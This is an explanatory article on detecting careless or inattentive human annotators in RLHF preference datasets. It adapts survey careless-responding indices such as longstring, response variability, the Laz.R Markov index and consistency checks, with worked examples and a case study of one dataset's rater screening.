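# Detecting inattentive annotators in human feedback data with consistency and response-pattern indices

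## Human preference data and the problem of inattentive raters

Human preference data record people's judgements of what a language model writes. Most often, each record shows which of two answers to the same prompt a person thought was better. Developers use these data to train chatbots in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters or annotators, and many do this as paid work through a company that sells the data. Some raters sometimes pick an answer without reading it.

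Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires, and over several decades they have developed statistics for detecting careless respondents from their answers alone. These statistics measure signs of carelessness such as very long runs of one option, too little variation, and contradictory replies to questions that mean nearly the same thing. Anyone with a preference dataset that identifies the raters can try to compute something similar. It is less clear whether the results would mean the same thing as they do for a questionnaire, because a choice between two chatbot answers is an unusual kind of questionnaire item.

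### From a click to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two model answers, and the rater picks the better answer. In the introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer may still be poor or even incorrect, because the rater only judges whether it is better than the other one.

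Some projects ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each answer instead. Others put both answers on one scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with five points and a tie in the middle, or with eight points and no tie. The developers who used the eight-point scale reduced it to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference for B (5) and a strong one (8) both became "B won".

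From these wins and losses developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the rewards to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot towards answers with high rewards.

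The formula has no term for the rater, so a label from someone who compared both answers line by line counts as much as one from someone who clicked the left-hand box. Suppose one label in ten is a coin flip. For a pair with a true gap of 2, A then wins about 84% of the time instead of the 88% expected from attentive raters, and the fitted gap falls to about 1.7. This effect is fairly mild, since A still comes out ahead. The damage is worse when careless raters follow something visible, such as length or a good first line, because the reward model then learns to score it highly. Lambert lists verbosity and "prefix bias" (the opening of an answer weighing too heavily in the choice) among the known faults of preference data, though attentive raters may well show them too.

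Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Carelessness breaks the link between preference and label. A careless rater might have preferred one answer if they had read both, but their click gives no information about that preference.

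### What counts as careless

*More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) defines careless responding as a failure to read or adequately process an item, so that the answer does not reflect where the person stands. It distinguishes this from choosing answers to look good, which takes some attention to the content. Careless responding is also commonly called insufficient effort responding. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* argues that an older name, random responding, is misleading because careless people often follow a pattern, such as repeating 1-2-3-4-5, and because humans cannot produce truly random sequences. That paper's definition covers both deliberate and accidental inattention but excludes people who distort their answers to create a particular image of themselves.

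All of these definitions depend on what the rater was thinking, but a preference dataset records only which answer the rater chose. For example, a rater might compare two answers to the prompt "My father is on blood pressure tablets. Can he take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Answer A says that a dose or two is fine for most people and should be taken with food. Answer B warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. If the rater picks A, the dataset records that choice but not the reason for it.

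Raters may choose answer A over answer B, which warns of a drug interaction, for different reasons. A careless rater clicks A because it is on the left, without reading both answers properly. An unskilled rater reads both carefully but has never heard of the interaction and mistakes the warning for padding. A rater who honestly disagrees knows about the interaction but thinks the risk from one dose is small and prefers the more direct answer. A saboteur sees that B is better and chooses A to spoil the data. A rater with no opinion reads both, has no preference, and clicks A because the page requires a choice. Survey researchers call this last kind of answer a non-attitude.

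Nobody can tell from this one record which of the five people made it, but a dataset builder would want to treat them differently. Training might help the unskilled rater but will not change what the saboteur does. The honest dissenter's label should stay, since it is what the dataset exists to collect. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reach a similar view about annotation in general, after reviewing 132 publications and conducting ten interviews with people who had run or done such work. They name five sources of trouble, which are error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator. These can look alike in the labels and often need different repairs.

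Agreement between raters, the usual measure of quality, cannot show whether they were paying attention, because people can agree when they all misread the instructions in the same way. For preferences, agreement may not even be meaningful, since two careful people can want different things. Detecting carelessness therefore requires either examining many labels from the same person or planting an item whose right answer is beyond dispute.

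It is hard to say how common inattention is among people who rate chatbots. For questionnaires, the estimates that Ertuna and colleagues collect range from 3% to 46% of respondents, depending on the sample and the detection method, with 8% to 12% typical for research samples. They also stress that carelessness is largely a temporary state that can come and go within one sitting, so a "careless rater" is often someone who was careless for only part of a session. The effect on results also varies. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations in which estimates were biased when 10%, or even 5%, of respondents were careless. By contrast, *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* (Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch, 2026) cites a case in which comparisons between countries stayed the same after researchers accounted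 for careless responding, which averaged 6%.

### Planted checks and computed indices

Researchers look for inattention in two broad ways, with direct checks and indirect indices. A direct check is an item planted to catch inattentive raters. In a questionnaire, it may be an instruction ("Answer with 'Disagree' for this item") or an absurd claim ("All my friends are aliens"). In a preference task, it can be a set of answers of which only one is relevant to the prompt. An indirect index is a statistic computed afterwards from raters' responses to ordinary items.

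A direct check has a correct answer set in advance, so it needs no model of how attentive people behave and works even for a rater who has done only a few tasks. But Goldammer and colleagues point out that planted items can confuse careful respondents and make them less cooperative with the researcher, and that a careful person may have a good reason for giving the "wrong" answer. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites a study in which some people did not give the expected answer even after reading the item aloud.

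Paid raters who do dozens of tasks can learn to recognize attention checks, and then need to read only those carefully to pass. Crude checks also require less attention than real comparisons. A rater can see at a glance that one answer is an essay and another a recipe, while two real answers from the same model may differ in a single clause.

Indirect indices avoid most of this because raters never see them and they take up no paid time. They also work on old data that contain no planted checks. But every index assumes something about what attentive answers look like, and someone must decide how unusual a response pattern has to be before it is flagged. Uglanova and colleagues know of no clear theoretical or statistical rule for setting these cut-offs, and note that small changes have repeatedly led to very different shares of flagged respondents.

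The indices fall into three families, according to the kind of oddity they measure.

- Answers that are too uniform. Longstring is the length of a person's longest run of identical consecutive answers, and intra-individual response variability (IRV) is the standard deviation of one person's answers across items.
- Answers that contradict each other. Even–odd consistency is the correlation, within one person, between scores from the two halves of several scales. Psychometric synonyms and antonyms are item pairs whose answers correlate strongly, positively or negatively, across the sample; a careless person breaks the correlation.
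- Answers that do not fit other people or a model. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a whole set of answers lies from the sample's norm, and person-fit statistics measure how improbable the set is under a model fitted to the data.

A rater who ticks "agree" on every item has a very high longstring but may look perfectly consistent on any two items worded in the same direction, while one who clicks roughly at random has unremarkable runs but constantly contradicts himself. Uglanova and colleagues report that combining several indices is generally recommended for this reason. Goldammer and colleagues tested 14 indices. Two belong to the family of uniform answers, eleven belong to the other two families, and the last is the average time per item, which requires a timing log as well as the answers.

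### What the questionnaire indices take for granted

In one experiment, Goldammer and colleagues had army conscripts watch a five-minute video of a man presenting himself and then describe his personality on a 60-item questionnaire. It had five scales, and half of the items were worded in reverse. This design meets the requirements of nearly every index. Even–odd consistency requires at least three scales to split. The synonym index requires pairs of items that correlate strongly (above 0.60 is a common threshold), ideally among respondents already known to be careful. Mahalanobis distance requires a sample norm, which exists here because everyone answered the same questions.

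The questionnaire versions of these indices assume that each person answers many items, that everyone answers the same items, and that the researcher knows in advance which items belong together. Preference datasets rarely meet these conditions. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) introduce a dataset called Community Alignment and compare it with two earlier ones: HH, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and PRISM, which focuses on conversations about values.

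| What the indices need | Questionnaire of Goldammer and colleagues | Preference datasets compared by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One person answers many items | 60 items each | A median of 19 comparisons per rater in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment; unknown for HH |
| Everyone answers the same items | Yes | One rater per prompt in HH and PRISM; in Community Alignment, 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each |
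| Related items are known in advance | Five scales, with normal and reversed items | No scales, and many prompts that the raters wrote themselves |

HH contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, an average of nearly 1,500 each, which would be enough for almost any index. But the release does not separate individual raters' judgements, so outside researchers cannot compute these indices.

The most fundamental problem is probably the lack of known relations between items. A psychologist knows before collecting any answers that a person who agrees with "I worry a lot" should disagree with "I am usually relaxed". But a rater who liked the short reply about ibuprofen need not like the short reply about income tax. Unequal sets of items are a separate problem, because two raters may differ only because of what they saw.

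### How one dataset screens its raters

Dataset builders mostly don't disclose what they do about inattention. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected the data. Companies that buy such data expect to discard some of it, especially from the early batches. Community Alignment is a useful exception because its builders, most of them at Meta, describe their checks in some detail.

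The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the best of four answers in conversations of two to four turns. They earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, which removes the incentive to rush that comes with being paid per task. Careless choices can still do harm. In training experiments on other data, Zhang and colleagues split each choice among four answers into three pairs, the winner against each loser, so one careless choice becomes three labels.

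Every rater first went through a training phase of ten tasks, 9.4% of which were attention tests. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the prompt requests an essay for a school science project. One answer is such an essay, and the others are a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The builders removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They also held back each "queue" of 500 raters from one country and language until its raters had passed at least 85% of their tests.

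The individual rule looks weak. If 9.4% refers to whole tasks, ten tasks contain about one test per rater on average, and a rater who meets only one test cannot fail two. If it refers to single turns, a rater would meet roughly two to four tests. Someone who clicks at random among four answers fails each test three times out of four, so the rule catches that person 56% of the time with two tests and 84% with three. These odds apply to a rater who reads nothing, whereas one who skims would nearly always pass.

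Written justifications probably did more to screen out inattentive raters. During training, raters explained their choice at every turn. Auditors graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and a queue could move on only when at least 85% of the explanations were of medium or high quality. In the main collection phase, the builders asked for a justification on 28% of annotations. They separately report that 44% of the comparisons in the dataset carry an explanation. They removed raters who repeatedly wrote poor justifications and those who showed what they call "active adversarial behavior", such as pasting the same feedback repeatedly or apparently having an AI tool write it.

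A justification is harder to fake than a click because the rater has to mention something in the answer. But it takes up both the rater's and an auditor's time. It also measures more than attention, since an attentive person who writes badly may fail the audit. The task instructions and the explanations were in English in all five countries, so a careful reader of Hindi or Portuguese could still be at a disadvantage.

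The builders removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality or performance checks. That is 9% or 10% of the total, depending on whether the 3,603 include them. This share is within the usual range for inattentive respondents in questionnaires, but the figures are not closely comparable because the removals also cover poor writing and suspected cheating.

Zhang and colleagues describe the attention tests as part of the training phase. After training, a rater could complete as many as 249 conversations, with the justifications as the main safeguard against lapses in attention. The account of the checks mentions no index computed from the raters' ordinary choices, though the median rater's 67 comparisons and the 2,582 shared prompts would have provided enough data for some such indices.

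## Indices of repetitive answering: longstring, response variability and sequence patterns

The simplest indices that Community Alignment could have computed from ordinary choices measure how repetitive a rater's answers are. They use only that rater's answers, in the order given, and need no related items or other raters for comparison.

### Runs and spread on a questionnaire

Maximum longstring is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. Average longstring is the mean length of all their runs, or the number of answers divided by the number of runs. Biemann, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, in *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research*, give the example 1-1-1-1-1-2-2, which has one run of five and one of two, so the maximum is 5 and the average is 7/2 = 3.5. High values of either are considered suspicious.

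According to *Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data*, the formal use of run lengths seems to have begun in 2005 with Johnson, who borrowed a technique that Costa and McCrae later described in print. Long runs are taken as a sign of low effort because, as Goldammer and colleagues note, staying on one option, or on two neighboring ones, takes the least movement of the cursor or pencil.

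Longstring does not detect the two-option version, since 4-5-4-5-4-5 has no run longer than 1. IRV, the standard deviation of one person's answers, does detect it, because such answers barely spread. For n answers x_1 to x_n with mean m, the formula is:

IRV = √( Σ (x_j − m)² / (n − 1) )

Researchers disagree about which values of IRV are suspicious. Marjanovic, Holden and colleagues (2015) proposed the statistic under an older name in *The inter-item standard deviation (ISD)* and flagged high values, arguing that careful people give similar answers to items about the same trait, while random responders' answers spread across the scale. Dunn, Heggestad and colleagues (2018) renamed it in *Intra-individual response variability as an indicator of insufficient effort responding* and flagged low values as a sign of straight-lining (choosing the same option item after item).

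An example with ten items about worrying shows how both can be right. Each item is answered on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Items 3, 5, 6, 9 and 10 have reversed wording, such as "I am usually relaxed". Reverse-scoring replaces each answer x to those items with 6 − x, so that a higher number always means more worry. The random answers are the first ten of a random sequence that Biemann and colleagues print.

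| Respondent | Answers | Longest run | Average run | IRV, raw answers | IRV after reverse-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 4 4 1 4 2 2 3 4 1 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.57 |
| Straight-lining | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Random | 4 5 2 1 4 2 1 5 1 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.71 | 1.65 |

The attentive person's raw answers have a mean of 2.7, and the squared distances from that mean add up to 14.1. Dividing by 9 gives 1.57, and the square root of that is the IRV, 1.25. After reverse-scoring, the same answers become 4 4 5 4 4 4 3 4 5 4, and the IRV falls to 0.57 because this person consistently reports worrying a fair amount.

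On the raw answers, the attentive person's IRV lies between those of the straight-liner and the random answerer, so a low IRV points to straight-lining and a high IRV to random answering. After reverse-scoring, the attentive person has the lowest IRV of the three. Marjanovic and colleagues reverse-scored their items and computed the index separately for each trait, so it made sense for them to treat high values as a sign of carelessness. *Procedures for Computing Indices of Careless Responding* (Yentes and Wilhelm, 2023) is the manual of a widely available software package. It documents a single IRV function for both uses and lets users choose whether to flag high or low values. The function can also split a questionnaire into sections, which helps to find people who stopped paying attention near the end.

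Marjanovic and colleagues compared answers from 134 students with 134 sets of answers from a random number generator. The average IRV was 0.92 for the students and 1.40 for the random answers. The latter is close to the standard deviation of equally likely answers from 1 to 5, which is √2, or about 1.41. The experiment therefore shows that careful answers on a good personality scale differ from uniform noise, but not how careless humans answer. Marjanovic and colleagues acknowledge that someone who keeps ticking the middle of the scale would pass as conscientious. They suggest a two-sided rule that accepts values within two standard deviations of the careful average, which is roughly 0.56 to 1.28 for their students.

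They also suggest that an IRV too high even for random answers may come from someone who contradicts themselves on purpose. Straight-lining can also produce such a value. A person who ticks 5 on all ten worry items gets an IRV of 2.11 after reverse-scoring, well above the random answerer's 1.65. An extreme IRV is a sign that the answers are odd, but a researcher has to look at the answers to see how. In the experiment with army conscripts, both indices only modestly beat chance at identifying people who were careless throughout.

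### Left and right clicks as coin flips

A preference pair offers two options, so there is no scale for the answers to spread over. Code a click on the left answer as 0 and a click on the right answer as 1, and let p be the share of right clicks. The mean of the answers is then p. A share p of them lies at a distance 1 − p from the mean, and the rest lie at a distance p. The average squared distance is

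p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

so the IRV is √(p(1 − p)), apart from a tiny correction for dividing by n − 1 instead of n. It is 0.5 for a rater who splits clicks evenly, 0.3 for one who clicks left 90% of the time and 0 for one who always does. It contains nothing beyond the share of left clicks, and slightly less than that, since 90% left and 90% right give the same value. Someone with preference data may as well count the clicks. IPIP, a project that publishes free personality items, suggests much the same for questionnaires, namely counting how often each person uses each option, though it warns that all such validity checks are controversial.

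If the software randomly decides which answer goes on the left, independently for each pair and with equal probability, an attentive rater's clicks behave exactly like a series of fair coin flips. The rater picks the better answer wherever it appears, so the random placement determines which side they click. Even a rater who prefers the shorter answer nine times out of ten clicks left about half the time, and their earlier clicks don't help predict the next one.

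This gives longstring something it lacks on questionnaires, which is a cut-off with a known error rate. Any k given choices all land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k), because the run can be on either side. In n choices, a run of length k can start in n − k + 1 places. Adding up the probabilities for all of them gives an upper limit:

P(a run of at least k in n choices) ≤ (n − k + 1) × 2^(1−k)

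If 200 choices between two options were fair coin flips, the probability of a run of at least 15 identical choices would be at most 186/16,384, or about 1.1%. The true probability is nearer 0.6%, because the sum used to calculate this limit counts a run of 16 twice and a run of 17 three times. The longest run in 200 fair flips is typically about 8.

A rater who always clicks left produces a run of 200, so a cut-off of 15 is certain to catch them, and it wrongly flags at most 1.1% of attentive raters. In a pool of 1,000 attentive raters with 200 choices each, it would flag about six. Raising the cut-off to 19 brings the expected number below one. The same reasoning works with more options. If software shuffles four answers every time, as it might in a dataset like Community Alignment, the limit is (n − k + 1) × 4^(1−k). Over that dataset's median of 67 choices, an attentive rater would have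 a less than 0.4% chance of clicking the same position 8 times in a row.

No statistic computed from the sequence of lefts and rights can distinguish a rater who clicks at random from a careful one, because every possible sequence is equally probable for both. Collecting more choices does not help. Detecting a random clicker requires knowing which answers were on the two sides and comparing the rater's choices with each other or with other people's.

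The same goes for a rater who doesn't read the answers but follows a rule for choosing between them. Someone who always picks the longer answer clicks left when the longer answer is on the left, which is half the time. This rater may well do more damage than one who always clicks left, because a reward model can learn to favor length but isn't given the screen positions it would need to learn to favor a side.

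People are bad at producing random sequences, so a rater who makes up answers might alternate too often or favor one side. This might make the rater detectable, but only to the extent that their answers differ from random ones.

Attentive raters' clicks may also differ from coin flips. Suppose a rater finds a fifth of the pairs too close to call and clicks left on those because the page requires a choice. If their other clicks split evenly, they click left 60% of the time overall. A test on the share of left clicks that wrongly flags about 1% of coin flippers would flag this rater more than half the time, even though they read every word. A cut-off of 15 on the longest run of identical clicks would flag them only about 3% or 4% of the time. A long run therefore seems safer evidence of carelessness than an uneven split between left and right, at least where the page offers no tie button.

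### When the sides are not shuffled

Using longstring to detect inattention depends on the software randomizing which side each model appears on. If the new model is always on the left, a click on the left is also a vote for the new model, and we can't tell from the click alone whether the rater was choosing the side or the model. A careful rater who prefers the new model four times out of five has roughly a 78% chance of producing a run of at least 15 lefts in 200 choices. Under this design, longstring mostly measures how much better one model is than the other, and filtering on it would remove the raters who saw the difference most clearly.

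Partial shuffling causes a milder version of the problem. Some interfaces might randomly assign the models to sides once per conversation and keep them there for every turn. A rater who prefers the same model throughout a four-turn conversation then produces four clicks in a row on the same side. Over 50 such conversations, a run of 16 clicks requires only four consecutive conversations with the preferred model on the same side, which is likely to happen by chance. Analysts can correct for this by counting conversations instead of clicks, or by simulating the software's actual shuffling many times to see how long the runs get.

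The data must also record the side of the screen on which each answer appeared and the order in which each rater did the tasks. None of these indices can be computed from a file that lists only the "chosen" and "rejected" answers without their positions. If the file has the positions but not the task order, only the total share of left clicks can be computed.

### Predicting the next answer from the last

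Longstring and IRV both fail to detect a rater who alternates between left and right, because the longest run is 1 and the clicks are evenly split. The equivalent patterns on a questionnaire are 5-1-5-1 and the staircase 1-2-3-4-5-4-3-2, which survey researchers call diagonal-lining.

Biemann and colleagues designed the Laz.R index (short for "lazy respondents") to catch these patterns. It is based on the idea that a careless person's answer depends on their previous answer, while a careful person's depends on the question. Careless answers would therefore form a first-order Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before.

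In one example, a respondent named John answers 50 items on a four-point scale by going up and down it: 1-2-3-4-3-2-1-2 and so on.

1. Count the transitions. Let n_ij be the number of times that answer j directly follows answer i. John's 50 answers contain 49 transitions. A 1 leads to a 2 nine times, a 2 leads to a 1 eight times and to a 3 eight times, a 3 leads to a 2 eight times and to a 4 eight times, and a 4 leads to a 3 eight times.
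2. Turn the counts into probabilities. Let p_ij be the share of all transitions from i that go to j. After a 1, John always gives a 2, so that probability is 1. After a 2, he gives a 1 or a 3 with probability 0.5 each.
3. Multiply each count by its probability, add up the products and divide by the number of transitions:

Laz.R = Σ p_ij n_ij / (N − 1)

where N is the number of items. For John, this is (9 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 8)/49 = 33/49, or 0.67.

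One can read the score as a success rate. Someone who knew John's transition probabilities and guessed each next answer by drawing from them would be right 67% of the time. The maximum is 1, for perfectly predictable answers, and the minimum is one divided by the number of options. John's score is below 1 because a first-order chain uses only the current answer to predict the next, which doesn't show whether his answers are going up or down. A chain based on the last two answers would include this direction, but it would need far more transitions to estimate.

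Straight-lining and the alternating patterns 5-1-5-1 and 4-5-4-5 all score exactly 1. The staircase on a five-point scale scores 0.63 over 50 items, while one of Biemann and colleagues' random sequences scores 0.27. The first ten items of that random sequence score 0.56, because almost any pattern looks predictable when there are few transitions. The ten attentive answers in the table above score 0.50. Biemann and colleagues recommend at least 20 items, but even that may be too few, since their random sequences on five-point scales still score about 0.4 at that length.

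Biemann and colleagues tested Laz.R on 874,434 completed copies of a 50-item personality questionnaire. Pure patterns were rare. Only 341 people ticked 1 throughout, and 66 kept the staircase going to the end. Many more mixed their patterns, for example by repeating one option for a while and then counting up and down. To compare indices, the researchers checked how extreme six typical patterns were relative to the real responses. All six were in the most suspicious 1% on Laz.R. On longstring, 5-1-5-1, 4-5-4-5 and the staircase were among the least suspicious sequences. IRV, with low values flagged, detected 4-5-4-5 but missed 5-1-5-1 and the staircase.

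Biemann and colleagues conclude that Laz.R cannot identify random answering, and they recommend pairing it with a consistency or person-fit index. They simulated 1,000 random respondents who chose each option equally often. On average, these looked less suspicious on Laz.R than about five out of six real respondents.

The five personality traits ought to be nearly independent, but their average correlation was 0.37 among the 5% of respondents with the highest scores on the index, compared with 0.13 among the rest. This is good evidence that patterned answers distort results. It is weaker evidence that the high-scoring respondents were careless, because repeating an option across different scales makes scores on those scales correlate, whatever the person's reason for doing it.

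A smaller study of 465 paid online workers gives more direct support. Some workers chose the same option or moved back and forth across the options for the whole questionnaire, and broke the pattern only to follow instructions such as "Please select 'agree'". A researcher who used only those instructions to check attention would have passed these workers, even though they kept to their pattern on three other planted items, such as "I have never used a computer".

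For questionnaires, Biemann and colleagues set the cut-off by sorting respondents' scores from high to low and finding the "knee" where the curve flattens. This flagged 6.4% of respondents to the personality questionnaire, 14.9% of those in a survey of job interests and 18.3% of the online workers. The method adapts to each sample, but it gives no error rate because the distribution of careful respondents' scores is unknown.

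With shuffled preference pairs, one does know. Biemann and colleagues credit the idea of using Markov chains for this purpose to Stark and colleagues, who in 2017 applied it to items with two options, and the two-option case turns out to be especially tidy. Laz.R then equals

1/2 + X / (2(N − 1))

Here X measures how unevenly lefts and rights follow each other. It is the sum of two terms, one for the clicks that came right after a left click and one for the clicks that came right after a right click. Each term is the squared difference between the number of lefts and rights among those clicks, divided by their total. For fair coin flips, X approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, which exceeds 9.21 only 1% of the time. With 200 choices, an attentive rater therefore has about a 1% chance of scoring above 0.523.

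The table applies this cut-off to six imaginary raters with 200 shuffled pairs each. It also shows each rater's longest run and share of left clicks. Values beyond the cut-offs are in bold.

| Rater | Longest run (cut-off: 15 or more) | Share of left clicks (cut-off: under 41% or over 59%) | Laz.R (cut-off: above 0.523) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks left | **200** | **100%** | **1.00** |
| Alternates strictly | 1 | 50% | **1.00** |
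| Clicks left 70% of the time, otherwise at random | about 12 | **about 70%** | **about 0.58** |
| Careful, except for 20 lefts in a row | **20 or more** | about 55% | about 0.51 |
| Clicks at random | about 8 | about 50% | about 0.505 |
| Careful throughout | about 8 | about 50% | about 0.505 |

Of the three statistics, only Laz.R detects the alternating rater. Only longstring detects the rater whose attention lapsed for 20 tasks, because the 180 careful choices dilute the lapse in any average over the whole session. Since carelessness often comes and goes within one sitting, there is a good case for computing both Laz.R and longstring. Using two tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and analysts should correct for this, for example by halving the error rate of each test.

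### Ratings that ought to be uniform

Shuffling the sides of preference pairs works like reversing the wording of questionnaire items, because anyone who responds to the content has to move between the options. The same holds when raters mark shuffled pairs on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A careful rater will use both halves of the scale equally often, but may still habitually avoid the extremes.

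Ratings of single answers have no such protection. If a form asks a rater to score each model answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and harmlessness, an excellent answer deserves 5-5-5-5, and so does the next one if it is just as good. Biemann and colleagues use this same sequence to warn against short questionnaires, because it gets extreme scores on Laz.R, longstring and IRV even when it is what the person meant. They add that without reversed items, researchers cannot tell a straight-liner from someone who holds the same view on every item.

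Their survey of job interests may illustrate the difficulty. It asked people how much they would enjoy each of 48 tasks and had no reversed items, and 388 people gave the same answer to all 48. Only 46% of them failed a common speed rule that requires at least two seconds per item. On the personality questionnaire, which did have reversed items, the figure was 80%. Biemann and colleagues take this as a sign that the speed rule misses careless people, but some of the slower ones may have read the 48 tasks and disliked them all.

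For model outputs, the problem grows as the models improve. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are entirely harmless, a careful rater who scores 200 of them has about a 97% chance of giving a run of at least 30 top marks for harmlessness. IRV has the same weakness because it depends on how much the quality of the answers a rater sees varies.

A form with several attributes can also create patterns in an attentive rater's scores. If it asks about helpfulness and then about padding, a good answer earns a 5 followed by a 1, and a series of good answers produces 5-1-5-1. Laz.R gives this sequence the maximum score of 1, the same score as a rater who alternates without reading. It is better to compute the indices separately for each attribute, for example on one rater's helpfulness scores from answer to answer. That removes the patterns caused by the form's layout, but a long run of fives will still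 be ambiguous unless some of the answers in it were clearly bad.

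## Indices of self-contradiction: related items and repeated items

Random clicking produces no detectable pattern in the sequence of left and right choices, so an analyst has to check whether a rater's choices are consistent with each other. Questionnaire researchers similarly compare a person's answers to items that measure the same thing. Preference datasets rarely contain such items, but a dataset builder can create an exact match by showing a rater the same pair twice.

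### Related items on a questionnaire

Even–odd consistency relies on a questionnaire having several scales, each with several items about one trait. A researcher computes it for one person at a time:

1. Reverse-score the items with reversed wording.
2. Split each scale into its odd-numbered and even-numbered items, and average the answers in each half. Five scales give five odd scores and five even scores.
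3. Correlate the odd scores with the even scores across the scales.

The table shows the scores of two imaginary people.

| Person | Half | Worry | Sociability | Orderliness | Curiosity | Kindness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Odd | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | |
| | Even | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Random | Odd | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | |
| | Even | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −0.10 |

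The attentive person's scores average 3.4 in both halves. For each scale, the odd score's difference from 3.4 is multiplied by the even score's difference, and these products add up to 3.95. The squared differences add up to 3.70 for the odd scores and 5.20 for the even ones, so the correlation is 3.95/√(3.70 × 5.20), or 0.90. Because each half has only half as many items as the full scale, researchers usually adjust the correlation upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which raises 0.90 to 0.95.

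With only two scales, the correlation is nearly always exactly 1 or −1, so the index requires at least three. Even five is very few, since a person who answers at random on five scales has about a one in five chance of scoring above 0.5 before the adjustment. An attentive person can also get a low score if they have much the same level of every trait, because there is then little variation between scales for the two halves to share.

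Psychometric synonyms do not require scales. The researcher first correlates every item with every other item across the whole sample, which means 1,770 correlations for 60 items. Pairs that correlate above 0.60 usually count as synonyms, and pairs below −0.60 as antonyms. The researcher then correlates one person's answers to the first item of each synonym pair with that person's answers to the second.

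Suppose someone rates five synonym pairs, answering 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 to the first items and 4, 2, 4, 3, 2 to the second. Their score is 0.95. Someone who gives the same first answers but answers 2, 4, 3, 5, 1 to the second items scores 0.20. For antonyms, a careful person's score should be strongly negative.

### Why preference pairs rarely have synonyms

Even–odd consistency can't be used on unrelated preference pairs because they have no scales to split. For the synonym index, groups of related items can be found from the data, but only if many people answer the same items, which they did not in HH and PRISM. In Community Alignment, the 2,582 prompts with ten or more raters can be paired in more than three million ways. Even if the same ten raters had answered both prompts, the correlation between two unrelated choices would typically differ from zero by about 0.3 by chance. With so many pairings,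 a threshold of 0.60 would accept a great many false synonyms.

An analyst could instead try to build scales from features of the answers, such as a rater's tendency to pick the longer answer, the more cautious one, or the one with more bullet points. The analyst would compute each tendency separately for the rater's odd-numbered and even-numbered tasks, then correlate the two sets. Ghafouri and colleagues define a related index, cross-item consistency, as the correlation among a person's responses to items that concern the same value.

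Such scales would be crude. A rater with 67 choices has about 33 in each half, so chance alone moves a share near 50% by about 9 percentage points. Careful raters may also have no general preference for longer or shorter responses.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Some raters happen to see nearly the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for these cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looked for similar embeddings among the prompts each person had rated. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

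The searches found many conflicts, but it's hard to be sure that two items are similar enough for a difference in ratings to count as one. In PluriHarms, a search with a looser similarity threshold found seven pairs of prompts. On inspection, only three pairs were equivalent, and in the other four, one prompt was clearly more harmful than the other. In PRISM, 135 of 136 apparent conflicts involved identical prompts, but only 65 of those also involved identical answers from the chatbot. In the rest, the rater may have liked one answer more than the other.

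Differences between near-duplicates matter even more for preference pairs, because both answers can change. A model usually writes something different each time it receives the same prompt. A rater who preferred the first answer on Monday and the second on Tuesday has not contradicted themselves if all four answers were different. A near-duplicate is therefore useful only if the prompt and both answers match closely, which probably happens too rarely to check most individual raters.

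### Circular preferences

Another kind of contradiction can arise when a rater compares three answers to one prompt, two at a time. If the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, their choices form a circle and no ranking fits them. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes measuring a rater's consistency by counting the triples without a circle. This check has the advantage of requiring no repeated items.

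Random choices often pass this check. Three comparisons with two options each have eight possible outcomes, and only two are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so a rater choosing at random passes 75% of the time. If raters may also declare a tie, 13 of the 27 possible outcomes are consistent, and the pass rate falls to 48%. Amidei therefore considers the check unsuitable when raters must pick a winner.

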